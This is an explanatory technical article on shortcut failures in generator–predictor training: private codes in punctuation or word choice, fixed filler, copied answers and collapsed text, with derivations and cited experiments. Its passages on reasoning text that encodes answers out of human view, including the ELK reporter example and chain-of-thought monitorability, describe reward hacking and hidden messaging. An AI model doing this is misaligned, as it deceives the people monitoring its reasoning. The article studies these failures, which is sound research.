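# Degenerate shortcut outputs when a text generator is trained only to help a downstream answer predictor

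## How the training works and what goes wrong

Some question-answering systems split the work between two models. The first, the generator, writes or selects intermediate text, such as a hint, an explanation, a reworded question or a chain of reasoning. The second, the predictor, uses that text to predict an answer. The generator sees no examples of good intermediate text. Its only reward is the answer score, which measures how well the predictor does on questions whose answers the developers already have. A known defect of this training is that the generator can settle on text that raises the score but gives a reader no information, such as one stock phrase for every question or a choice of punctuation that the predictor has learned to decode.

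The method is appealing because it is cheap. Questions with answers are plentiful, whereas human explanations are expensive to collect, as Latcinnik and Berant (2020) pointed out in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation*. Researchers still build such systems. In *RoDeL* (2026), a teacher model writes answers to questions about a document, a separate step encodes them in a small set of extra weights that serves as memory, and a student model uses that memory to answer questions. The teacher's reward is the student's average reward minus a penalty for invalid responses.

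How much the defect matters depends on what people do with the text. Latcinnik and Berant wanted it to explain what knowledge a language model uses when it answers. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, fine-tune other models on the generator's raw output, so a trick that works only on the original predictor would be useless to them. Others inspect a model's written reasoning for signs of unsafe behaviour. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, say such reasoning needs legibility, meaning that a human can follow it, and coverage, meaning that it contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Text in a code is not legible, and near-empty text lacks coverage.

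### One question, from input to reward

Suppose the question is "Where should milk go so that it stays fresh?", and the choices are fridge, oven, bookshelf and drawer. Without a hint, the predictor gives "fridge" a probability of 0.6. The generator then writes the hint "cold place in the kitchen", and with this hint added to the question, the predictor gives "fridge" a probability of 0.9. The reward is the natural logarithm of that probability, about −0.11, compared with −0.51 without the hint, and the training step makes the generator a little more likely to write such hints. If the generator had written "quince quince quince" and the predictor had for some reason given "fridge" a probability of 0.95, the reward would have been higher, at about −0.05.

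Over a whole training set, the generator's objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a^\star)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log q_\phi(a^\star\mid x,z)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the question, $a^\star$ is the correct answer, and $D$ is the training set from which both come. The generator, with weights $\theta$, writes the intermediate text $z$ with probability $p_\theta(z\mid x)$ given the question. The predictor, with weights $\phi$, then gives the correct answer with probability $q_\phi(a^\star\mid x,z)$ given the question and the text. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The maximisation is over $\theta$ alone if the predictor is fixed, and over both $\theta$ and $\phi$ under joint training.

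Latcinnik and Berant used this objective for multiple-choice questions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to train chains of thought. Some systems replace the logarithm with accuracy or with the probability itself. Raising the correct answer's probability from 0 to 0.01 hardly changes a probability reward but changes a logarithmic one enormously. An exact match is very unlikely for a long written answer, so the probability gives almost no signal, but the logarithm still gives one.

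### How a score becomes a change in the generator

The predictor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The generator is harder to train because it picks whole words, and gradients can't pass through a discrete choice such as "cold" or "warm". Two methods work around this problem.

Policy gradient treats the text as a series of actions and the score as their payoff. The trainer samples several texts for the same question, scores each one, and moves the weights along

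$$\big(R(z)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z\mid x),$$

where $R(z)$ is the answer score for text $z$ and $b$ is a baseline, often the average score in the group. If four hints score −0.1, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.9, the first becomes more likely, the last less likely, and the middle two stay where they were. GRPO, the variant that Cetin and colleagues use, also divides by the spread of the scores. In this simple form one number covers the whole text, so a useless word in a successful hint gets as much credit as the word that did the work.

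When one model both generates the text and predicts the answer, the gradient has a second term, $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a^\star\mid x,z)$. This term amounts to supervised training on the correct answer, given whatever text came before. The model can therefore improve its score by answering better, without improving the text.

The other method is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). The generator scores every word in its vocabulary, adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the word with the highest total. This is a fair sample from the generator's own distribution, and the predictor reads only that word. To compute the gradient, the trainer replaces the word with a softmax, a smooth blend of all the words, which has a derivative where the choice of a single word does not. The resulting gradient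 is approximate, and its errors depend on a temperature setting. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that a low temperature gives little bias but high variance. Latcinnik and Berant chose this estimator. It requires the two models to share a vocabulary because the gradient must pass back through the predictor's input, whereas policy gradient needs only a score for the output.

Without a constraint, either method pushes the generator towards whatever scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the optimum for a pure reward is a language model that puts all its probability on the top-scoring string, or on several if they tie. The usual remedy is a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer subtracts from the reward $\beta$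 times the divergence between the generator and a reference language model, usually the generator as it was before this training. In practice, the penalty for each word is roughly $\beta$ times the gap between its log-probability under the generator and under the reference, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

A high enough reward can outweigh the penalty on unusual text. Korbak and colleagues show that the best generator under the combined objective gives each text a probability proportional to $p_0(z)\exp(R(z)/\beta)$, where $p_0$ is the reference model. A string that is a million times less likely than an ordinary hint under the reference model therefore becomes equally likely under the best generator if its reward is $13.8\beta$ higher. At $\beta=0.1$ that is 1.38, about the gain from raising the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The penalty also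 measures how usual a text is, not what it means. Always choosing one of two equally common synonyms adds only 0.69 to the divergence, whatever the choice signals.

### Design choices that open or close shortcuts

A predictor that sees the question can answer without the text. Latcinnik and Berant argue that if it also starts from the same weights as the generator, it has no incentive to use a hint, since it can extract the same knowledge from its own weights. Recent language models show a similar tendency even without this training. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that adding explanations changed the models' predictions only a little when the class names were visible. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, therefore hide the question, so that everything the predictor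 uses has to pass through the text. The predictor then needs the text, but hiding the question does not by itself make the text readable. Viteri and colleagues grant that a powerful enough generator could in principle work out the answer and store it there directly.

Giving the generator the correct answer makes it easier for the generator to copy the answer into its output or signal it through a code. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) studies generators that justify a prediction by selecting words from the input, called a rationale. One version of its generator receives a label predicted from the full text, and the paper warns that such a generator need only pass that label on to the predictor. Withholding the answer is a partial defence at best, because a generator that can guess the answer accurately can copy or encode its guess instead.

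A code also works only if the predictor can decode it. Under joint training the predictor can learn to do this, since each update fits it to whatever the generator currently writes. A fixed predictor cannot learn new conventions, but the generator can search for quirks it already has. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes generators that exploit predictor biases human readers cannot see, and names pretraining as one possible source of these biases.

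Sharing one set of weights couples the generator and predictor even more closely, because every update to one also changes the other. The works above combine these choices in different ways.

| Work | Predictor sees the question | Generator sees the answer | Predictor changes in training | One model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latcinnik and Berant, simple predictor | No | No | Yes | No |
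| Latcinnik and Berant, large predictor | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | Selected words only | A predicted label, in one version | Yes | No |
| Viteri and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cetin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

### Five forms of failure

The examples here are invented. Most show the intermediate text for two questions, the milk question (correct answer "fridge") and one about where to bake a loaf (correct answer "oven").

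*Ignored text* is text the predictor does not use. The predictor gets the answer from the question alone, so the score is the same whatever the generator writes, and training does not favor meaningful text over nonsense.

- Milk: "harbour seven because"
- Loaf: "purple under the"

A *private code* signals the answer through a convention between the two models rather than through the ordinary meaning of the words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives a toy case with two classes, in which the generator selects the first word of the input for one class and the last word for the other. The word's position reveals the class, whatever the word is. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a version in which a comma stands for one class and a full stop for the other. Researchers working on word selection call this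 degeneration, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) still describes it as the generator and predictor colluding on trivial patterns.

Coded text can look ordinary. The same problem came up in an alignment theory contest for ways to make an AI report what it knows. Many entrants proposed rewarding a "reporter" model for being useful to a second AI. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter could pass on large amounts of information by varying its phrasing and syntax without changing the meaning. It could also encode information in arbitrary answers to questions on which humans are unsure.

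- Milk: "Kitchens are handy."
- Loaf: "Kitchens are useful."

*Fixed filler* is text that is nearly the same for every question. It contains no information about any particular answer, but it raises the score by shifting the predictor's general behaviour, for example towards answers of the expected length.

- Milk: "The answer, in one common word, is"
- Loaf: "The answer, in one common word, is"

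In *answer copying*, the generator gives the answer instead of reasons or evidence for it. Cetin and colleagues treat an explanation that merely repeats the solution as the extreme case of a shortcut. Revealing the answer is a fault only when the explanation offers nothing else. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimated that human explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another.

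- Milk: "Fridge. It is the fridge."
- Loaf: "Oven. It is the oven."

In *text collapse*, the intermediate text shrinks to almost nothing during training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues observed it with long written answers. *Thinker* (2025) also encountered it, and therefore gave no reward to responses below a minimum length.

- Milk, early in training: "Milk spoils when warm, and the fridge is the cold place in a kitchen."
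- Milk, late in training: "So"

These categories overlap. A one-word text may be a copied answer, a code word or the remains of an explanation, and often nobody can tell which without testing the predictor.

### Unfaithful explanations and odd but useful text

A more familiar complaint about language models is that they give an answer and then supply reasons that played no part in it. Such explanations usually read well, but their claimed link to the answer is false. A private code, fixed filler or a copied answer does affect the predictor, and the problem is its content. Ignored text is the closest to the familiar complaint, because the answer does not depend on the words there either. Viteri and colleagues make a related distinction between informativeness, where the text alone is enough to produce the answer, and faithfulness, where the text mirrors the model's whole internal process.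 Their training aims only at informativeness.

Strange wording doesn't prove failure either. When asked what would use a musical instrument, one of Latcinnik and Berant's generators produced "band orchestra music concert sing". Each word is relevant to the question in its ordinary sense, and human raters judged such lists more reasonable than the more natural phrases of a generator trained to imitate correct answers.

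## Theory: why the answer score does not require meaningful text

The answer score depends on the text only through the predictor's output. A short calculation shows the extent to which meaningless text can still score well, which depends on what each model receives as input.

### When both models see the question

Suppose the generator sees only the question, while the predictor sees both the question and the generated text. Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the true distribution of correct answers to question $x$. If a question has one correct answer, that answer has probability 1, and if the question is ambiguous, the probability is spread over several answers.

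The generator works from the question alone, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with the answer. The text therefore adds nothing to what the question already implies, so $p(a\mid x,z)=p(a\mid x)$. For one question and one text, the expected score is

$$\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log q_\phi(a\mid x,z)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log p(a\mid x)-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log\frac{p(a\mid x)}{q_\phi(a\mid x,z)}.$$

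The first sum on the right is minus the entropy of the answer. The second is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predictor's. Averaging over questions and texts gives

$$J=-H(A\mid X)-\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid x,z)\big).$$

$H(A\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains when an ideal predictor sees the question, and neither model can change it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the true ones. So the text can raise the score only by moving the predictor's probabilities closer to those an ideal predictor would give without any text.

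The milk question has one correct answer, so the answer's entropy is zero and the loss is all divergence. The hint "cold place in the kitchen" reduces the loss by cueing relevant knowledge in the predictor, and "quince quince quince" reduces it by exploiting a quirk, but both enter the formula in the same way. If the predictor were perfect, all texts that didn't worsen its predictions would earn the same score, which is the case of ignored text.

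A hint adds no information about $a$ beyond what is in $x$, even when the generator has learned facts that the predictor has not, because $p(a\mid x)$ already reflects every fact about the world, including the fact that milk spoils when warm. If the predictor has not learned such a fact, its divergence from $p(a\mid x)$ is larger, and a hint that supplies the fact reduces that divergence.

The general principle is that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with another variable (the data processing inequality). *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies this to each stage of a language model and finds that neither the output nor anything computed from it can have more mutual information with the right answer than the input has. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves a similar upper bound for any loss with a finite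 set of actions. This includes rewards for accuracy, where the actions are the possible answers.

### Information that a limited predictor can use

Shannon's theory assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. In its example, intercepted encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't.

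Xu and colleagues start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors available under some limit, and define

$$H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](a)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to A)=H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that the family can reach given $X$. The second, usable information, is how much $X$ lowers that loss compared with no input, written $\varnothing$. If the family contains every possible predictor, both reduce to Shannon's quantities. With a limited family, decrypting the messages raises their usable information from almost nothing to a great deal. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this does not contradict the data processing inequality, because decryption makes existing information easier to use without creating any. A good hint likewise makes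 the information in a question easier to use.

Here the relevant quantity is what the text adds for a reader who already has the question, $H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X)-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X,Z)$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls this usable conditional information. The score then splits into three parts:

$$J=-H(A\mid X)-\big[H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X,Z)-H(A\mid X)\big]-\big[\mathbb{E}[-\log q_\phi]-H_{\mathcal V}(A\mid X,Z)\big].$$

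The first bracket is the loss due to the limits of the whole predictor family, and a text shrinks it by making the question easier for the best predictor in that family. The second is the extra loss from using this predictor instead of the best one, and a text can shrink it by compensating for this predictor's own flaws.

A private code is highly usable information, so the first bracket can include tricks as well as honest help. If the family contains a predictor that maps a comma to "positive", the comma counts in full. Usable information depends on what the family can decode, not on whether a person could follow the text. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses usable information to measure how changes in presentation steer AI agents.

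*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a newer measure, the structural information that a computationally limited observer can extract from data. Randomly shuffled pixels have high entropy but almost none of this structure. The measure separates patterns from noise, but it still does not separate meaningful text from a code, because a code is also a pattern.

### When the predictor sees only the text

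Hiding the question from the predictor changes the identity to

$$J=-H(A\mid X)-I(A;X\mid Z)-\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid z)\big).$$

The new middle term is the information about the answer that the question contains and the text leaves out. Text that is empty, or the same for every question, now scores badly. With two equally common labels it leaves the predictor guessing, at a cost of $\ln 2=0.693$ nats per question. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

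The text now has to convey information, but only the answer probabilities. A paragraph of reasoning and a single symbol get the same score if the predictor outputs the same answer probabilities given either one. If length is penalized at all, the symbol scores higher.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this for models that select input features, such as pixels, and pass only those to a predictor. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the training objective penalises each additional selected feature. Then the best selector picks at most one feature per example. It predicts the class itself and encodes it in the choice of feature, so the feature's value need not matter. If the input does not fully determine the label, different combinations of selected features can encode different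 class probabilities.

Jethani and colleagues also show such a code in practice. They trained an existing method, L2X, on images of handwritten digits and let its selector pass only one pixel to the predictor, which reached 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit, so the selector must have signalled the class through the pixel's position.

Their second lemma concerns a less obvious omission, in which the selector leaves out the input that determines which other inputs matter. Suppose that a troponin test, which measures heart injury, determines whether cardiac imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's survival. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the relevant scan, and the predictor can infer what it needs to know about the troponin result from which scan it receives. The prediction is then as good as it can be and everything in the explanation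 is relevant, but the explanation omits a test that mattered for every patient.

### When the generator sees the answer

If the generator also sees the correct answer, the text can tell even an ideal reader something new. With a predictor that sees the question, the identity becomes

$$J=-H(A\mid X)+I(A;Z\mid X)-\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\|\,q_\phi(\cdot\mid x,z)\big).$$

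The highest possible score is zero, and a text that states only the answer reaches it if the predictor repeats what it reads. If a question has two equally likely answers, an explanation based on the question alone can score at most −0.693 on average, while a copied answer still scores zero. An explanation can also reach zero when the question is unambiguous, but the predictor then has to infer the answer from the reasoning instead of repeating a word.

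The original ceiling still applies when a generator receives only a predicted label, as in one version of *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, because the prediction comes from the input and so adds no information.

### A private code against an honest explanation

In the comma-or-full-stop code that Chang and colleagues describe, the predictor receives only one punctuation mark. Length limits don't prevent this, because a rationale could hardly be shorter.

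The shortcut works even though punctuation is unrelated to the label in the original data. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the class, but the generator's choice to show it can reveal a lot. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* attributes degeneration to this selection, which can make a pattern depend on the label even if the two are independent in the original data. Removing misleading correlations from a dataset therefore doesn't prevent degeneration.

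Suppose that the two labels are equally common and the generator infers the right one 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. A predictor that has learned the code gives the signalled label a probability of 0.9. The average cost is

$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325\text{ nats}.$$

Now suppose the generator writes an honest explanation instead, and the predictor reads the right label from it 85% of the time. With equally well-calibrated probabilities, this costs

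$$-0.85\ln 0.85-0.15\ln 0.15=0.423\text{ nats}.$$

The code wins by 0.098 nats per question. It would win under an accuracy reward too, by 90% to 85%.

Ordinary prose is easier to misread than a choice between two marks, and a little misreading is enough to produce this gap. If each explanation argues for the label that the generator inferred, and the predictor mistakes one in sixteen for an argument for the other label, accuracy drops from 90% to 85%.

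Meaningful text can still score higher than a code if it lets the predictor correct the generator's mistakes. For example, a generator may misjudge the decisive sentence of a review, but if it quotes that sentence, a better predictor could read it correctly. A code passes on only the generator's verdict, including any errors. Codes therefore have the greatest advantage when the generator is more accurate than the predictor.

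### Fixed filler against a useful hint

Fixed filler doesn't need a code. Suppose a predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 on every question, partly because it spreads probability over longer phrasings such as "in the fridge". A prefix like "The answer, in one common word, is" raises this to 0.46. The gain is

$$\ln 0.46-\ln 0.40=0.14\text{ nats}$$

on every question, although the prefix says nothing about any of them.

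Genuine hints can easily earn no more than that. If they raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.70 on a quarter of the questions and do nothing for the rest, the average gain is $0.25\ln(0.70/0.40)$, which is also 0.14 nats. The filler is probably easier to learn, because hints have to be different for each question, while the same filler words earn a reward on every question, so each batch of training reinforces them.

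Xu and colleagues prove that a variable independent of the answer has no usable information about it, so a constant prefix has none. A constant prefix added to a question also contributes none, provided that for every predictor that reads the prefix, the family contains another that gives the same answers without it. Any gain then comes entirely from the second bracket above, the shortfall of one particular predictor. A predictor trained alongside the generator can learn the preferred answer format itself, which removes the filler's value, but a fixed predictor cannot, so the filler keeps earning reward.

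The form of the reward also matters. If the predictor always outputs its most probable answer, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.46 may not change the output or increase an accuracy reward. If the predictor samples its answers, the same rise increases expected accuracy by six percentage points.

### How early text locks in

These calculations compare finished strategies but do not show how training would reach one. Under joint training, the outcome depends heavily on the first texts the generator produces, because the predictor starts fitting them immediately.

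An experiment in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* shows how readily a predictor can fit uninformative text. The generator selected about a tenth of each beer review without regard to the label, and a predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little of the reviewers' opinion. The first predictor had learned accidental patterns and did not generalise well to held-out reviews.

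Such patterns can then shape the generator. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe a generator that happens to select a dash from negative reviews early in training. The predictor learns to associate the dash with negative reviews, so the generator keeps selecting it. Liu and colleagues also find that the predictor learns faster than the generator. In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) attribute this difference to the discrete selection step. The predictor changes smoothly with each update, but the generator rounds its scores to "select" or "skip", so its selection can stay the same through many updates while the predictor fits it more and more closely.

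*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls the resulting deadlock interlocking. In its simplest example, the generator selects one of two sentences, and sentence 1 is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination, so lower is better.

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
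| Generator selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1, but a generator and predictor that start at a loss of 2 are stuck there. If only the generator switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never learned to predict answers from that sentence. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20.

Changing the generator gradually doesn't help either. Suppose it selects sentence 1 with probability $\pi$. The loss is $\pi+20(1-\pi)$ with the first predictor and $10\pi+2(1-\pi)$ with the second. Even with the better predictor at each $\pi$, the loss rises from 2 at $\pi=0$ to 7.33 at $\pi=2/3$ before it falls to 1 at $\pi=1$. Gradient training moves in the direction that reduces the loss, so it stays at $\pi=0$, where the loss is 2.

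The paper proves that this shape is general. For any given predictor, the average loss is a linear function of the generator's selection probabilities. If the best predictor is used for each set of probabilities, the loss is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. A concave loss can have a separate low point at each corner, where the generator always makes the same choice. The argument also applies to written text, because the average loss is linear in the probabilities of whole texts too.

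The barrier exists only because each predictor in the example is good at one sentence and bad at the other. A predictor that could handle both would have a loss of 1 on sentence 1 and 2 on sentence 2, so the total loss would fall steadily as the generator selected sentence 1 more often. But a predictor can learn to handle both only if it is trained on both, which can't happen if the generator never selects sentence 1.

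To test this, the paper trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. First sentences usually describe appearance, while the task was to judge aroma or palate. Human annotators found relevant evidence in the first sentence of only 0.5% of aroma reviews and 0.2% of palate reviews. When the predictor had 10 rounds of this skewed training, the generator later selected the first sentence in 14.5% of aroma reviews and 63.9% of palate reviews. With 20 rounds, the figures rose to 80.5% and 100%. In the 20-round palate run, the predictor was still right 75.6% of the time, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

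Concavity may not explain the most extreme case. Soft attention, which blends the sentences instead of selecting one, should in theory escape interlocking, but a version of the system that used it also chose the first sentence in 97.3% of palate reviews after 20 rounds. The paper's tentative explanation is that the predictor's gradients had become too small for it to recover.

### Whether a pretrained generator would find a code

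The generators in the interlocking experiments had to learn their selections from scratch. A pretrained language model starts out writing ordinary sentences, and lock-in can then protect meaningful text, because the predictor fits that text and the generator scores lower if it switches to an unfamiliar code.

A code also earns very little reward at first. If the choice of punctuation agrees with the label with probability $0.5+\delta$, the mark by itself raises the answer score by about $2\delta^2$ nats for small $\delta$. The gain is only 0.005 nats at 55% agreement, compared with 0.368 (by the exact formula) at 90%. Some accidental agreement therefore has to appear and grow before either model gains much from the code.

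Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best formal support for this optimism in *RL's Razor*. They found that policy-gradient training moved models less far from where they began than supervised fine-tuning did, even without a KL penalty. They explain that policy gradient trains on the model's own samples and so only reweights texts that the model already produces. They prove that, for a reward of 0 or 1 and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

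In the simplest case, this policy is the starting model restricted to its successful texts. Suppose 30% of the generator's initial texts succeed as ordinary hints, and one in a million succeeds through a code. After training, the code accounts for about one text in 300,000, an increase due only to the removal of the failed texts.

The theorem applies less well to the training described here. It covers the choice among texts that earn equal reward, but two texts almost never give the answer exactly the same log-probability. A code that scores even slightly higher than every meaningful hint is the unique optimum, however rarely the generator produced it at the start. The theorem also assumes a fixed reward, while joint training changes the reward as the predictor learns. Training may still stop long before it finds a rare code, but that does not change the optimum.

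Many shortcuts are common in ordinary language model output, such as the phrase "The answer is", very short replies, and plain statements of the answer. Starting near meaningful text offers little protection against these. The argument that it prevents shortcuts is most convincing for codes that look like gibberish.

A code can also develop within meaningful text. A generator could keep writing sensible explanations while its choice between "handy" and "useful" came to signal the label. Neither model would have to adopt a worse strategy along the way. Once the predictor relied on the signal, the rest of the explanation would contribute less to the score, so training would do little to keep it accurate.

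The theory cannot determine how often training reaches any of these optima. That depends on how likely the starting model is to produce a usable pattern by accident and how quickly the predictor learns it. Researchers have to measure both in training runs.

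## Experiments with models that select words from the input

Much of the evidence on private codes comes from generators that only select words from their input. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design using beer reviews, which average 145 words and come with separate ratings for appearance, smell, palate and taste. The generator gives each word in a review a probability of being selected, then uses these probabilities to sample a set of words, called the rationale. The predictor estimates the ratings from the rationale alone.

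The two models train jointly, without any examples of good rationales, to minimise the average of

$$\|\hat y-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t m_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|m_t-m_{t-1}|.$$

Here $y$ is the true rating, $\hat y$ is the predictor's estimate, and $m_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The second term penalizes each selected word. The third penalizes each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours whole phrases. No term in the objective measures the meaning of the selected words, because Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable.

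The rationales scored well on about 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the topic of each sentence. Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance, and the corresponding figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. But this measure only checks the topic of the sentence, so even a comma counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

This design isolates private codes well because a predictor that ignored the rationale would have to guess, and the generator can't write a label or stock phrase of its own. If meaningless words still predict the label, the information must come from which words the generator selected. Researchers can also compare the rationales with passages that people marked as relevant.

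The results apply only partly to freely written text. Most later experiments use two labels, so a code needs to convey just one bit, and a review contains dozens of interchangeable words that could convey it. A generator that writes its own hints has more ways both to build a code and to be helpful, and it can simply state the answer. Many of the generators that select words are also small networks trained from scratch, so they lack a language model's initial tendency to produce sensible text.

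### Codes that appeared in training

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* describes a task built to provoke the failure. The task used only the part of each beer review that describes appearance, and counted scores above 0.5 as positive. It penalised rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words. A predictor that read the full text reached 82.3% accuracy on held-out reviews. Lei and colleagues' design reached 76.4%, and its generator tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". Most of these reviews begin with the beer's colour, so the generator nearly always has a colour word available and can use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one.

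This evidence for a code is indirect. The paper infers the code from the kind of words selected and from the lost accuracy, without testing how the predictor responds to each colour. Colour is a real part of a beer's appearance, and some reviewers may prefer dark beers. If there was a code, it was a poor one, since a perfect code would have let the predictor match its accuracy on the full text. The paper attributes the lost accuracy to such codes fitting the training reviews but generalising badly.

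A clearer case came from the version of the generator that receives a predicted label. On a balanced version of the appearance task, with rationales of about eight words, its predictor reached 87.0% accuracy, almost equal to the 87.1% from the full text. But a separate predictor trained on the *unselected* words reached 85.8%, so those words still contained nearly all the evidence. When words were selected at random, the unselected words gave a similar accuracy (83.1%), but the selected words gave only 74.3%. The label-aware generator therefore removed no more evidence than random selection did, even though its selections predicted the label about as well as the full review. For example, from a review that compared a beer to swamp water, it selected ". looks", "no" and "no".

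A code based on position also appeared in more recent work. In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) trained generators to select one whole sentence per review, using reviews together with altered copies that had the opposite label. In most cases, the generator eventually picked the opening sentence for one class and some later sentence for the other. This is close to the toy example of the first and last word, but nobody designed it. The pattern is hard to notice because each rationale is an ordinary sentence, and it appears only when someone compares many reviews.

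To avoid these shortcuts, Plyler and Chi discarded suspect versions of the model. They divided each document into tenths and counted how often the generator selected from each tenth for each class. They rejected any version in which the two classes differed by more than 20% in any tenth, and applied the same test to the first and second sentences. This filter catches generators that signal the class through the position of the selected words, but would miss one that used punctuation or vocabulary instead.

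Before joint training, Liu and colleagues deliberately taught the generator to encode the label by selecting or omitting the first word of a review. They stopped this pretraining at different levels of agreement between the first-word choice and the label, then trained the generator jointly with a new predictor. The task was to judge palate. The table reports the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that human annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the generator selected. A perfect match scores 100.

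| Agreement between first-word choice and label, before joint training | Accuracy after joint training | F1 after joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 63.1% | 87.2% | 43.9 |
| 66.6% | 83.9% | 42.7 |
| 71.3% | 84.1% | 10.8 |
| 75.5% | 87.6% | 8.8 |

Without the planted code, F1 was 65.5. Joint training did not remove the code, and the genuine rationale almost disappeared somewhere between 67% and 71% agreement. This failure was not visible in accuracy, which was highest in the run with the worst rationales. The threshold comes from one aspect of one dataset and may differ elsewhere, but it roughly indicates how much accidental agreement is enough for a code to replace the genuine rationale.

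### How a clean dataset acquires a false pattern

Some misleading patterns exist in the data before training begins. *Towards Faithful Explanations* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a negative film review that says the film "received a lukewarm response" on review sites. The phrase is correlated with negative reviews, but a person would not count other people's opinions as a reason for this reviewer's verdict. To find such phrases, Yue and colleagues take a small set of human-marked rationales and look for runs of three or more words that a trained generator selects but the annotators did not. They then train the predictor to give every class the same probability when given one of these phrases.

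*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* studies patterns that the generator itself creates. A particular generator $g$ chooses the rationales $Z$ seen in training, so the pairs of rationale and label $Y$ come from $P(Y,Z\mid g)$. Under this distribution, even a pattern unrelated to the label in the data can predict it. Earlier methods instead treat the pairs as samples from a fixed distribution $P(Y,Z)$.

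Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing both commas and full stops. The presence of a full stop gives no information about the label. Now suppose a half-trained generator happens to select a full stop from 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma from the rest. A predictor that labels a review positive when given a full stop and negative when given a comma is right 60% of the time. Once the predictor has learned this, the generator scores better by selecting full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the pattern.

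The paper's experiment with random patterns, described earlier, supports only part of this account. Training rewarded the generator only for short, continuous selections, which gave it no incentive to signal the label. The predictor had probably memorised accidental details of the training set. The experiment therefore shows how easily a predictor fits noise, but not that a generator then amplifies it. The planted code is better evidence for amplification.

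### A second predictor for the unselected words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* turned its test for leftover evidence into a training method. The main predictor learns to predict the label from the selected words, while a second predictor learns to do so from the unselected ones. The generator then pays the penalty

$$\max\{L_{\text{selected}}-L_{\text{unselected}}+h,\;0\},$$

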